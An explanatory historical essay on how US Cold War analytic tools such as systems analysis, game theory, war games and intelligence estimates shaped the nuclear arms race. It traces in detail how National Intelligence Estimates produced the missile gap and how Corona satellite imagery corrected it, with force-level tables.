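# Cold War Strategic Analysis Tools and Their Effect on Arms Racing

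## What were the tools, and how can one tell whether they fed an arms race?

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union ran from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, to the end of the 1980s. In an arms race, each side builds weapons at least partly in response to what the other has or is expected to have soon. Officials in both countries had to decide how many weapons to buy without a clear view of their rival's forces, and for a kind of war that nobody had fought. American officials relied on four kinds of analytic tool: systems analysis, game theory, war games and intelligence estimates. They used the same kinds of tool at different times to justify buildups and to cap them.

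### The competition in numbers

Each side had three ways to deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. A bomber takes hours to arrive and its crew can turn back, but one bomb can destroy the airfield where it waits. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a land base to the other superpower in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. A submarine missile does much the same, but from a boat that is hard for the enemy to find. The US Navy first deployed a submarine with Polaris missiles in November 1960. The Air Force put its first Minuteman, the ICBM that became the backbone of the American force, on alert on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) gives both dates.

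The table gives launchers in the order bombers / ICBMs / submarine missiles, with the warheads they carried.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads | Event or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 447 / 0 / 0 | 200 | – | – | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1956 | 1,470 / 0 / 0 | 2,123 | 22 / 0 / 0 | 84 | Soviet long-range bombers appear |
| 1960 | 1,515 / 12 / 32 | 3,127 | 104 / 4 / 30 | 354 | Missiles join the bombers |
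| 1962 | 1,306 / 203 / 144 | 3,451 | 133 / 30 / 72 | 481 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1967 | 558 / 1,054 / 656 | 5,330 | 159 / 701 / 87 | 1,349 | US missile launchers level off |
| 1972 | 457 / 1,054 / 656 | 7,873 | 157 / 1,547 / 503 | 2,573 | First treaty limits |
| 1980 | 376 / 1,054 / 592 | 10,608 | 157 / 1,398 / 990 | 7,480 | Both sides have multiple-warhead missiles |
| 1989 | 311 / 1,000 / 592 | 12,477 | 162 / 1,356 / 949 | 11,320 | Berlin Wall falls |

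By 1953 both countries also had hydrogen bombs, which Vaynman and Williams (2005) describe as roughly 1,000 times as powerful as the earlier fission weapons.

These are outside estimates and are not precise to the last digit. Only about 225 of the 447 American bombers of 1949 could carry an atomic bomb. Norris and Cochran warn that even US government agencies had no agreed count of Soviet forces, because they used different counting rules and had different interests. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary that draws on the historian Raymond Garthoff and on Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, lists 156 American ICBMs, compared with 203 in the table, and more than 6,000 American warheads, compared with 3,451.

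The table also excludes all weapons built for the battlefield and for war at sea. Including artillery shells, depth charges, air-defence missiles and atomic land mines, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The world total peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that all countries have built over 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American, Soviet or Russian.

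The United States was ahead for most of the arms race. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) puts the American lead in numbers of weapons during the buildup at six to ten years. The United States was ahead even when American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

### Why a vulnerable force creates pressure to shoot first

A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the enemy, and a second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive it. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a study of how nuclear rivals judged their own vulnerability, Milne (2017) calls two states mutually vulnerable when each can count on its second-strike forces under likely conflict conditions.

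A hypothetical example shows why a force's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size. If two countries each keep 100 bombers on ten airfields, and one bomb can destroy an airfield, whoever attacks first can destroy the other's whole force with ten aircraft. War could then start even if neither government wants it, because each may suspect that the other is about to attack and know that the other suspects the same. If each country instead has 100 single-warhead missiles in separate silos, and a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo, an attacker who fires every missile destroys about 50 and has none left, while the other side still has about 50. The forces are the same size in both cases, but in the second there is much less reason to attack first.

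American commanders worried about the first situation and responded by keeping their forces on alert. Norris and Cochran estimate that about two-thirds of American strategic forces in service were on alert, including nearly all the ICBMs and 30 percent of the bombers. Each alert bomber carried about 22 weapons on average, to get as many weapons as possible into the air before an attack hit the bases. The Soviet Union kept more than 80 percent of its ICBMs on alert but none of its bombers, and had only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time. Norris compares the American posture to a coiled spring and thinks it was lucky that the Soviets did not copy it.

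Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Planners usually want it for damage limiting, which means reducing the harm an enemy attack would do. Missile defence and shelters serve the same purpose. But the other country sees missiles that could disarm it and a defence that could intercept whatever it fired back. If it responds by building more weapons, the first country is no safer than when it started. This is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure.

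The argument over an anti-ballistic missile system (ABM), a defence against incoming missiles, showed both halves of the dilemma. According to the State Department historians' summary of records from the Johnson years, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, cited a Soviet defensive system called Tallinn as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build an American ABM. American intelligence could not at first tell whether Tallinn was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. Analysts later concluded that it was weak and no major threat to American retaliation. Meanwhile, Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, was warning that Soviet leaders apparently felt "under the gun" too and would react to an American ABM accordingly.

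The security dilemma explains an arms race only if both sides would settle for being safe. Many participants in the debate did not believe that about the Soviets. "They only understand force," General McConnell told his colleagues in December 1966. If he was right, holding back would have achieved nothing. Much of the dispute over the tools stems from this disagreement, which calculation could not settle because the analyst had to assume an answer before starting.

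### The four tools and who paid for them

**Systems analysis** compares alternative forces or policies by cost and by effect on a stated objective, under several assumptions about the enemy. For example, the objective might be for enough bombers to survive a surprise attack to reach 100 targets. The analyst prices options such as more bombers, more airfields, shelters and better warning, then calculates how many aircraft each saves per dollar under a weak Soviet attack and a strong one. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the answer depends on who chose the figure of 100 targets.

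**Game theory** is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The analyst lists each player's options, puts a value on every combination of choices, and works out what a player who reasons well would do. In the simplest model of an arms race, each of two governments either builds weapons or holds back. If each most wants to build while the other holds back, and least wants to hold back while the other builds, both build, although both would have preferred that neither did. If each most wants neither to build, both can hold back as long as each trusts the other to. The method is the same in both cases, and the results differ because the analyst gave the players different preferences.

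In a **political-military war game**, teams play governments in an invented crisis while a control group decides the consequences of their moves. The game gives players experience of a crisis but does not produce a recommended number of missiles. Some players were officials who might later have to handle a real crisis.

**Intelligence estimates** provided the description of the enemy that all the tools above used. The main document was the National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in footnotes. An estimator can judge what forces a rival will probably have or the most it could have. Treating the maximum as the probable figure produces a worst-case estimate. Milne puts mathematical models of a nuclear attack or exchange in a separate category, since calculating how a war would go is a different task from counting a rival's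 missiles. He notes that secrecy still restricts access to official American models from after the early 1960s and to Soviet models from the whole Cold War. Historians therefore know far more about what Americans said in defence of their forces than about the calculations on either side.

RAND, a research organisation in California, did much of the early work. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces, soon to become the Air Force, set it up in 1946 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to keep the civilian scientists who had worked on the war. RAND split from Douglas in 1948 to become a nonprofit. The Ford Foundation gave it a loan and guaranteed another, for $1 million in operating capital, and in 1952 enlarged its own loan so that RAND could branch out, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. But the Air Force continued to pay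 for RAND's military research. That research included the Air Force's first budget organised by program, in 1952, and a 1954 study of where to put strategic air bases, both of which RAND lists among its landmarks.

The Air Force had a stake in the bombers and missiles it was paying RAND to study. RAND calls its approach strictly nonpartisan, and its staff had unusual freedom to choose subjects. But the Air Force's interests could still have shaped the questions analysts asked, even if they answered them honestly.

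Who controlled a tool could matter as much as what it contained. From 1958, a U.S. government committee estimated the damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States in a general war. The Johnson administration abolished the committee and gave its functions to the Defense Department. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the president's board of intelligence advisers, later tried to revive the studies. According to the State Department's summary, Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor as defense secretary, blocked the attempt.

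### Fed or restrained?

Norris collects examples of the military services asking for far more nuclear weapons than they got. General Thomas Power, who ran the Air Force's bomber and missile command, suggested 10,000 Minuteman missiles to President Kennedy, but the force levelled off at 1,000. Some Navy officers spoke in 1958 of 100 Polaris submarines, and the Navy bought 41. An Army general told Congress that his service alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, nearly five times the largest stockpile the American services ever had in total.

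The American ICBM force of 1967 was about a tenth of what Power wanted, but this is weak evidence that analysts restrained the buildup. His request may have been an opening bid, and budgets would have cut it anyway. Whether the force looks restrained also depends on the baseline, since it was almost ninety times the size of the 1960 force.

A fair test therefore needs the number in between, the one the analysts recommended. It also needs dates, because if an official had settled on a figure before the study began, the study was a justification, however good it was. Finally, it needs some view of what would have happened without the analysis. McNamara turned down requests for more Minuteman missiles and resisted the ABM, and in the ABM fight he argued from assured destruction, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on the attacker after absorbing a first strike. He may have believed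 the argument, but he was also working for a president who had to pay for the Vietnam War, and the State Department's historians note that the war affected the budgets of all the services. The best evidence that a tool fed or restrained the race comes from cases where the analysis came before the decision and contradicted what its sponsor wanted, and someone with power then changed course. Where the analysis supported what the sponsor already wanted, it is safer to conclude that it supplied the reasons.

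Norris would go further. He contends that the numbers were arbitrary whatever their size, and that deterrence was elastic enough to justify anything anyone wanted. In his view, rivalry between the services, faith in technical superiority, and an overactive idea of what deterring the Soviets required kept the race going. His example is the MX, a ten-warhead missile. Around 1980, officials said it was absolutely essential to have 200 of them, shuttled among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, but the Air Force eventually deployed 50. This is good evidence against the stated requirement, but weaker evidence that analysis never changed the numbers, because an arbitrary number can still be lower than it would have been if nobody had argued about it.

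"Fed the arms race" can also mean at least three things: more weapons, more money, or a higher risk of war. These do not move together, and even different counts of weapons can move in opposite directions. Tsui's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, a page begun in 2000 and updated since, quotes the Defense Department's figures for the whole American stockpile: 31,255 in 1967 and 22,217 in late 1989, a fall of 29 percent. Over the same years, American strategic warheads more than doubled. The National Academy of Sciences shows that total American explosive power declined steadily from the mid-1960s. Soviet ICBMs fell from 1,587 in 1974 to 1,398 in 1980, while the warheads on them rose from 1,587 to 5,002. The race can therefore appear to speed up or slow down depending on which series is used.

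A country can spend money on protecting its weapons instead of adding firepower. The MX shelters would have cost a great deal without adding any warheads, and were meant to remove a Soviet reason to strike first.

Risk is the hardest of the three to judge because there was no nuclear war, and so no rate to measure. It has to be inferred from indicators such as vulnerability and alert practice, which can conflict. With Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, a surprise attack could in theory have destroyed 80 to 85 percent of American strategic weapons, according to *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*. If the same share of the 6,000 American warheads counted in that summary had been destroyed, at least 900 would have survived, about three times the whole Soviet arsenal. A big American force made a Soviet first strike look hopeless, which presumably lowered the risk. But the Air Force also guarded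 against surprise by flying armed bombers around the clock, and stopped in 1968 only after two serious accidents, in Spain and Greenland.

### Cautious and competitive actors

A cautious actor would accept a mutual limit in exchange for safety, while a competitive actor seeks a lead even at higher shared risk. Milne similarly distinguishes states that accept mutual vulnerability as lasting, and want only forces that can survive and retaliate, from states that keep trying to escape it. She finds that neither superpower ever reached a clear or constant consensus for accepting vulnerability, although the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid 1960s.

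Her distinction concerns states, but it can apply equally well to an office or a person. Through the mid-1960s the Joint Chiefs pressed for more Minutemen, higher-yield warheads and an ABM, while McNamara, in the same government and with the same intelligence, resisted all three. A cautious government that only wants to be able to retaliate may still spend heavily on submarines.

People also moved from one side of the line to the other. In June 1967 McNamara spoke of "what an insane road we are both following", a remark the National Security Archive quotes in a caption. At that month's summit he lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why missile defences were destabilising. But in September he announced that the United States would develop a missile defence against China.

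## How did intelligence estimates create a missile gap that did not exist?

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies agreed in National Intelligence Estimate 11-8-59 that the Soviet Union would probably have between 140 and 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but it had only four by then. The analysts explained their reasoning in enough detail to show where it went wrong.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between the ICBM force the United States had planned and "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of the one the Soviets would build. This comparison caused the alarm, although nobody ever counted more Soviet ICBMs than American ones.

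### Bombers, Sputnik and the Gaither report

The agencies had already made a similar mistake about bombers. At Moscow's Aviation Day display in July 1955, ten new Bison heavy bombers flew past the stands, turned around out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers thought they had seen 28. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that people later blamed this deception for the "bomber gap".

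To get from a trick with 18 aircraft to a forecast of nearly 800 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960, analysts also had to assume that the Soviets wanted such a fleet. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) attributes this assumption to mirror-imaging, in which American estimators projected their own preferences onto the Soviets, even though the Soviet Union had little experience of long-range bombing. Air Force witnesses told a Senate inquiry that Soviet long-range bombers would outnumber American ones by 1959 (Krepon, 2012). The Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

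By 1958, photographs of Soviet aircraft factories from the U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, had helped CIA analysts lower their estimate of Soviet bombers. The shortfall in bombers then became a reason to expect ICBMs. In a 1968 paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who ran the agency's imagery analysis, wrote that one influence on the missile estimates was the belief that Moscow had cut back its bombers to build missiles.

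Garthoff shows that between 1954 and March 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. Then the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and in October launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the agencies moved the date forward to 1958 or 1959 and in December projected up to 500 missiles by mid-1961. The launches showed that the Soviets had a working rocket, but they gave very little evidence of how many missiles the Soviets would build.

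A committee named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, reported to President Eisenhower in November 1957, between Sputnik and the December estimate. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The committee went much further and called for a faster missile programme and a 50 percent rise in military spending. Eisenhower kept the report secret and mostly ignored it, but its conclusions leaked and gave his opponents something to quote. The journalist Chalmers Roberts wrote about it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival".

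### Fewer tests than expected

New evidence could also lower the missile estimate. In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, reconvened a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. At its previous meeting, in November 1958, the panel had known of ten Soviet ICBM tests and had expected 20 to 30 more by July. It now learned of only 15 more.

A country rushing a missile into service would presumably test it as fast as it could. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and dropped the idea of a crash effort. It expected the Soviets to have only about ten operational missiles in the near future. The panel lowered the estimate even though several members worked for companies or military services that built American missiles and that stood to gain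 from a frightening Soviet programme.

The panel did not lower its estimate nearly enough, and still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962. Analysts also disagreed about what the slow pace of Soviet testing meant. Garthoff writes that CIA, Army and Navy analysts saw a long pause in the tests of 1958–59 as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force argued that the Soviets had finished solving their problems and were already deploying. The Air Force was wrong, but analysts could not prove this from the number of tests alone.

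### How the analysts reached 140 to 200

The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* contains the conclusions of NIE 11-8-59. The analysts started with the missile's reliability and accuracy, because the number of missiles a Soviet planner would need depends on both.

The underlying arithmetic is simple. If one missile has a probability *p* of destroying a target, then *n* independent missiles will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A planner who wants a 90 percent chance of success needs enough missiles to bring that figure down to 0.1. A National Security Council paper of July 1960, from the Executive Office of the President, works this out for a target hardened against blast:

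| Soviet missile | Distance within which half land | Reliability | Missiles needed | Implied *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of January 1960 | 3 nautical miles | 75% | 33 | about 7% |
| Best of mid-1963 | 1.5 nautical miles | 80% | 8 | about 25% |
| Possible, 1965–70 | 1 nautical mile | 75–85% | 4 | about 44% |

The last column follows from the formula. Raising reliability from 75 to 80 percent would only cut the number of missiles from 33 to about 31, so almost all of the drop to 8 must come from better accuracy or a bigger warhead, whose size is blank in the text. A modest error in estimating Soviet missile accuracy could therefore change the number of missiles by a factor of several.

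The analysts then counted targets. They assumed that the United States would complete the forces it had already approved, and that Soviet planners could work out roughly what those forces were from public sources. The main targets were the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and ICBMs.

They calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give "a very high assurance" of severe damage to SAC's air bases and to missile sites without blast protection. The chances of severely damaging hardened sites were much lower. Even after such an attack, the Soviets would have to expect retaliation from bombers already in the air, some of the hardened missiles, and aircraft carriers and submarines.

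The majority of analysts thought Moscow would not pay for a missile force of 400 to 500 by 1961. Such a force would have required a crash programme, taken money from other Soviet priorities, and probably provoked an American response. The analysts saw no sign of such an effort, and they doubted that the Soviets would spend so much for less than "decisive military superiority".

The analysts inferred a smaller Soviet goal of having enough missiles to deter an American attack, and to strike first if one seemed about to come. This seemed consistent with the steady pace of testing and with the Soviet habit of spreading money across different kinds of forces. But the goal did not specify how many missiles would be enough. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the range came from the output of one missile factory and the high end from the output of two. The long calculation about American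 bases had mostly ruled out a bigger force, and the figure in the estimate depended on how many factories the analysts supposed were at work.

Army and Navy intelligence projected about 140 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force leaned towards 200. Parkinson and Potter compared the projections with the actual size of the force, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

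| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed projection of launchers | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Norris and Cochran count slightly fewer, 30 at the end of 1962, but the difference is small beside a forecast of at least 250. The agreed range was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, less than a year and a half after the forecast, and four to five times too high for mid-1963.

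The Air Force's figure for mid-1961 fell inside the range that everyone accepted, although the Air Force is often remembered as the source of the exaggeration. Its estimates differed from the others only for later years. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, credited the Soviets with a better missile than the others did, so he thought that fewer than 200 launchers could seriously damage SAC's bases. He also expected Soviet leaders to keep building after they could deter an attack, until they had decisive superiority, and his projection rose to 880 launchers by mid-1964. His disagreement with the majority about the later years was largely about Soviet motives, so photographs of missiles could not have settled it.

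By August 1960 the analysts no longer trusted the target calculation. In the next estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they wrote that the calculation's results varied too much with the assumptions to show what the Soviets were aiming for. They offered three illustrative programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. Army and Navy intelligence chose 200, Dulles chose 400, and the Air Force chose 700. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes. The range of figures reflected the uncertainty better, but it was less useful as a check on anyone because a politician could now find an official number to support almost any view.

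### What the analysts could not see

In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, reported that nobody had yet identified a Soviet ICBM launch site apart from the test range. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It could confirm only the test range and rated none of the others even probable. The U-2 had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and its flights there ended on 1 May, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph several of the suspected sites.

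How much an analyst should learn from finding nothing depends on how likely missile programmes of different sizes are to escape notice. Suppose she first thinks that a large programme and a small one are equally likely. If a large programme would escape notice half the time and a small one 95 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate of the chance of a large programme from 50 percent to about 34 percent. If her photographs cover so little ground that either programme would almost certainly escape notice, finding nothing should barely change her estimate.

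The Air Force took roughly the second view and said that the search was missing the evidence. But there were also no signs of the workers and factories needed to build a large missile force, in addition to the lack of launch site photographs. Inlow had estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need many factories and as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. In the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were discarding negative evidence and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although his own figure for 1963 was still more than twice the real one.

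The biggest fact missing from the estimates was the Soviets' decision to deploy only a handful of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and to concentrate on its successors. Stoertz's paper dates this decision to some time in 1958. The SS-6 was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon, because its super-cooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. American analysts saw the Soviets continue to test it and reasonably concluded that they meant to deploy it. The SS-6 was also the main Soviet space rocket, and the Hyland panel had asked whether some of the supposed missile tests were for space flight.

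Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that he would have preferred not to give a number. He was confident about the missile's design and performance, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He gave numbers because the threat was so serious that he felt he had no choice. Stoertz adds that American defence planners needed figures for their own work. To meet that need, the estimators put a poorly supported guess into a table with a row for each year.

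### Possible missiles and probable missiles

Before 1960, American officials often assumed the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could. The December 1957 figure of 500 missiles was close to an estimate of what the Soviets could achieve with maximum effort. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, told Congress that earlier figures had described "theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones described what the Soviets would probably do. On this basis, he said there was no missile gap.

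Thomas Gates's listeners were suspicious because his predecessor as defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had told Congress a year earlier that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who ran the Senate hearings, wanted to know why the administration had changed how it estimated Soviet missile strength just when the change gave a convenient answer. CIA director Allen Dulles replied that the agencies had also learned more about the Soviet programme. This was true, but he could say little about how they had learned it.

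Gates was right to switch from estimating the possible Soviet force to estimating the probable one, but this fixed only part of the problem. NIE 11-8-59's figure of 140 to 200 launchers was meant to be the probable force, and it was still at least 35 times too high. Confusing the possible with the probable helps explain the 1957 estimate of 500 missiles, but not why analysts were still so far off in 1960, after they had stopped making that mistake.

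A milder form of the same habit may have survived. Looking back over the whole period, Garthoff describes a belief among intelligence officers that underestimating the enemy could bring disaster, while overestimating him would only mean buying too much insurance. An analyst who believes this can choose the higher of two plausible figures at every step without calling any of them the worst case, and after a long chain of assumptions her estimate will be much too high.

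Garthoff objects that the insurance was itself risky, because American forces built against an imaginary threat could lead the Soviets to create a real one. He says estimators almost never considered this. NIE 11-8-59 is a partial exception, because it predicted that new hardened American missile sites would sharply increase the number of ICBMs the Soviets needed. But it treated the American programme as given and did not consider how its own forecast might affect that programme.

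### Who wanted the number to be high?

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev created the false impression of a missile gap by exaggerating his country's missile production. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun. In June, a CIA paper presented this claim as fact. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was Khrushchev's hoax.

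The Air Force also stood to gain from high estimates, since a large Soviet force would seem to justify its own bombers and ICBMs. It kept its own list of suspected launch sites and at first did not share the supporting data with the committee responsible for checking them.

Democratic candidates for president could use the gap against a Republican administration. In October 1960 John F. Kennedy said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the popular story that nobody had told Kennedy otherwise before he took office. According to the Arms Control Association, officials had given him lower figures, but he chose to believe the Air Force. The official figures were also far too high. McNamara later told Kennedy, in a secretly recorded conversation in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*,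 that the gap was "a myth in the country that did great harm".

### Biased analysts or missing evidence?

One explanation of the missile gap is that the people making the estimates had reasons to exaggerate. Parkinson and Potter give this some support, saying that the dissents of August 1960 served the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave low figures, and the Air Force gave high ones.

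Institutional self-interest explains why the agencies' estimates differed much better than it explains why they were all too high. In August 1960 the highest projection for mid-1963 was three and a half times the lowest. In February of that year, the lowest figure for mid-1961 had been 35 times the actual number, even though it came from two services with every reason to play down Soviet ICBMs. The State Department had no missile programs to promote and still leaned towards the high end. American analysts also did not always overestimate. Wohlstetter (1974) points out that they later underestimated Soviet deployments for longer than the missile gap had lasted.

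Missing evidence also explains only part of the error, because British intelligence worked from very similar raw material and produced more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. This suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error. Most plausibly, the American agencies started from too high a number because they all feared guessing too low and expected the Soviets to deploy any missile that worked, and institutional interests then pushed their estimates apart.

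In his 1968 paper, Stoertz argued that the estimates contributed to the missile gap crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the shock of Soviet rocket launches and politicians' public comparisons of Soviet and American programmes. He noted that the agencies neither published their estimates nor made those comparisons.

This belief was convenient for the CIA. Stoertz wrote the paper so that the agency's director could use it with an incoming administration. Edward Proctor, the main drafter of NIE 11-8-59, signed the note passing on his superior's approval for its use in the CIA's history. But the dates mostly support Stoertz, since Sputnik, the Gaither report and the first alarm all came before the estimate of December 1957. The estimates gave the alarm a figure and kept it going. McElroy's three-to-one warning would have been much harder to make if the official forecasts had stayed where they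 were in early 1957.

By 1960, Eisenhower's officials were even using an intelligence estimate to argue against a panic. NIE 11-8-59 was far too high, but it was lower than earlier forecasts. When Dulles took it to the Senate, he faced an afternoon of hostile questioning for being too relaxed. He might have persuaded the senators if he could have shown them that the Soviets had only four launchers. The agencies did not lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers until September 1961, after satellite photographs had begun to show the missile sites and eight months into Kennedy's presidency.

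## What changed once satellites could count the missiles?

On 7 June 1961 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers ready to fire. On 21 September they estimated 10 to 25. The Soviets had four in the middle of that year, so the agencies had corrected most of their error in fifteen weeks. The lower estimate took away the best argument for an urgent American missile buildup, but the United States still built about 1,000 Minutemen.

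### Guessing how much they had missed

The June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), still could not confirm a single launch site outside the Soviet test range. It judged the evidence reasonably good for two to four operational complexes, each a cluster of launchers with its own support buildings. But a force of 50 to 100 launchers would need 10 to 15 complexes, between two and a half and seven and a half times as many. The estimate made up the difference by judging how fast the Soviets were probably working and how much American intelligence had probably missed.

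Army and Navy intelligence read the same evidence and correctly estimated only a few launchers. The State Department estimated 75 to 125, and the Air Force at least 120.

At the JFK Library's panel on the missile gap, Fred Kaplan, a journalist and historian of nuclear strategy, suggested why the majority was cautious. Almost everyone in American intelligence believed that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States. A dozen missiles could not do that, so an analyst who accepted such a small number also had to reconsider what the Soviets were trying to achieve. Kaplan was inferring motives, but his explanation fits the June estimate, which said that 50 to 100 launchers might already be enough to attack every operational SAC air base.

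### Satellites, a spy and a test range

Corona was a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower approved in February 1958. The satellites took photographs on film and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft could catch in mid-air. The fourteenth launch, in August 1960, was the first to return usable pictures of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird's CIA volume *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* says that single mission produced more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground.

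The first film contained no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. A second successful flight in December photographed a suspected site at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, but analysts still could not confirm that it had ICBM launchers. The decisive photographs came in the summer of 1961.

By then Oleg Penkovsky had told the CIA that the missile gap was a hoax. The agency wrote up his claim on 16 May, three weeks before the June estimate, but the majority still settled on 50 to 100 launchers. One colonel could be misinformed, or the Soviets could be using him to mislead. Parkinson and Potter conclude that his word alone could not end the belief in a missile gap, although it supported an argument for a small Soviet force that had seemed "almost heretical". Penkovsky also provided thousands of pages of secret documents, which explained how Soviet missile units were organised and what they did at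 each level of readiness, information that satellites could not have photographed.

American monitoring of the test range at Tyuratam provided a third kind of evidence. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded there during a launch. Moscow announced that Marshal Nedelin, commander of its missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts gradually worked out what had happened, partly from the unusual number of aircraft flying to the range. In 1961 they saw the Soviets testing two new types of rocket, and only about half the launches succeeded. The Soviets evidently had a successor to the SS-6, their first ICBM, but it was not ready.

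NIE 11-8/1-61, the September estimate, appears in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It describes three complexes that satellites had seen under construction, where trucks would bring missiles to pairs of launch pads. The pads closely resembled one at Tyuratam that the analysts believed was for a new, smaller missile, and looked quite different from the massive, rail-served pads of the SS-6. The analysts did not expect the new missile to enter service until the second half of 1962, so they could count the launchers at these sites and still conclude that hardly any of them worked yet.

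The agencies also now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, so failing to find missiles was much stronger evidence that few existed than it had been in early 1960. If the Soviets had scattered ten operational complexes at random across those areas and the Americans had covered exactly half, the chance of seeing at most one would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent. The analysts had only one serious candidate for an operational complex, at Plesetsk. The Soviets did not choose sites at random, so the real odds were less extreme.

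On 6 September General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, sent the White House an early warning that the June figure was "probably too high". Analysts had assumed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-6 steadily, but now believed that Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

### A forecast that worked

The September estimate was still too high, but its forecast for 1963 was good. Yur'ya, the most advanced of the new complexes, had eight launchers, and the Soviets needed at least two years to build it. Most of what they could have ready by mid-1963 therefore had to be under construction already or about to be.

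For the high end of the range, analysts started with 25 working launchers. They added eight launchers for each of 12 complexes, eight of which might already be under construction and four of which might be started by the end of the year. That makes 121, close to the 125 they published. For the low end, they started with 10 launchers and added eight complexes, which makes 74. The actual number in mid-1963 was 91.

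| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| June, majority | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June, State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| June, Army and Navy | A few | 100–200 |
| June, Air Force | At least 120 | About 550 |
| September, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual | 4 | 91 |

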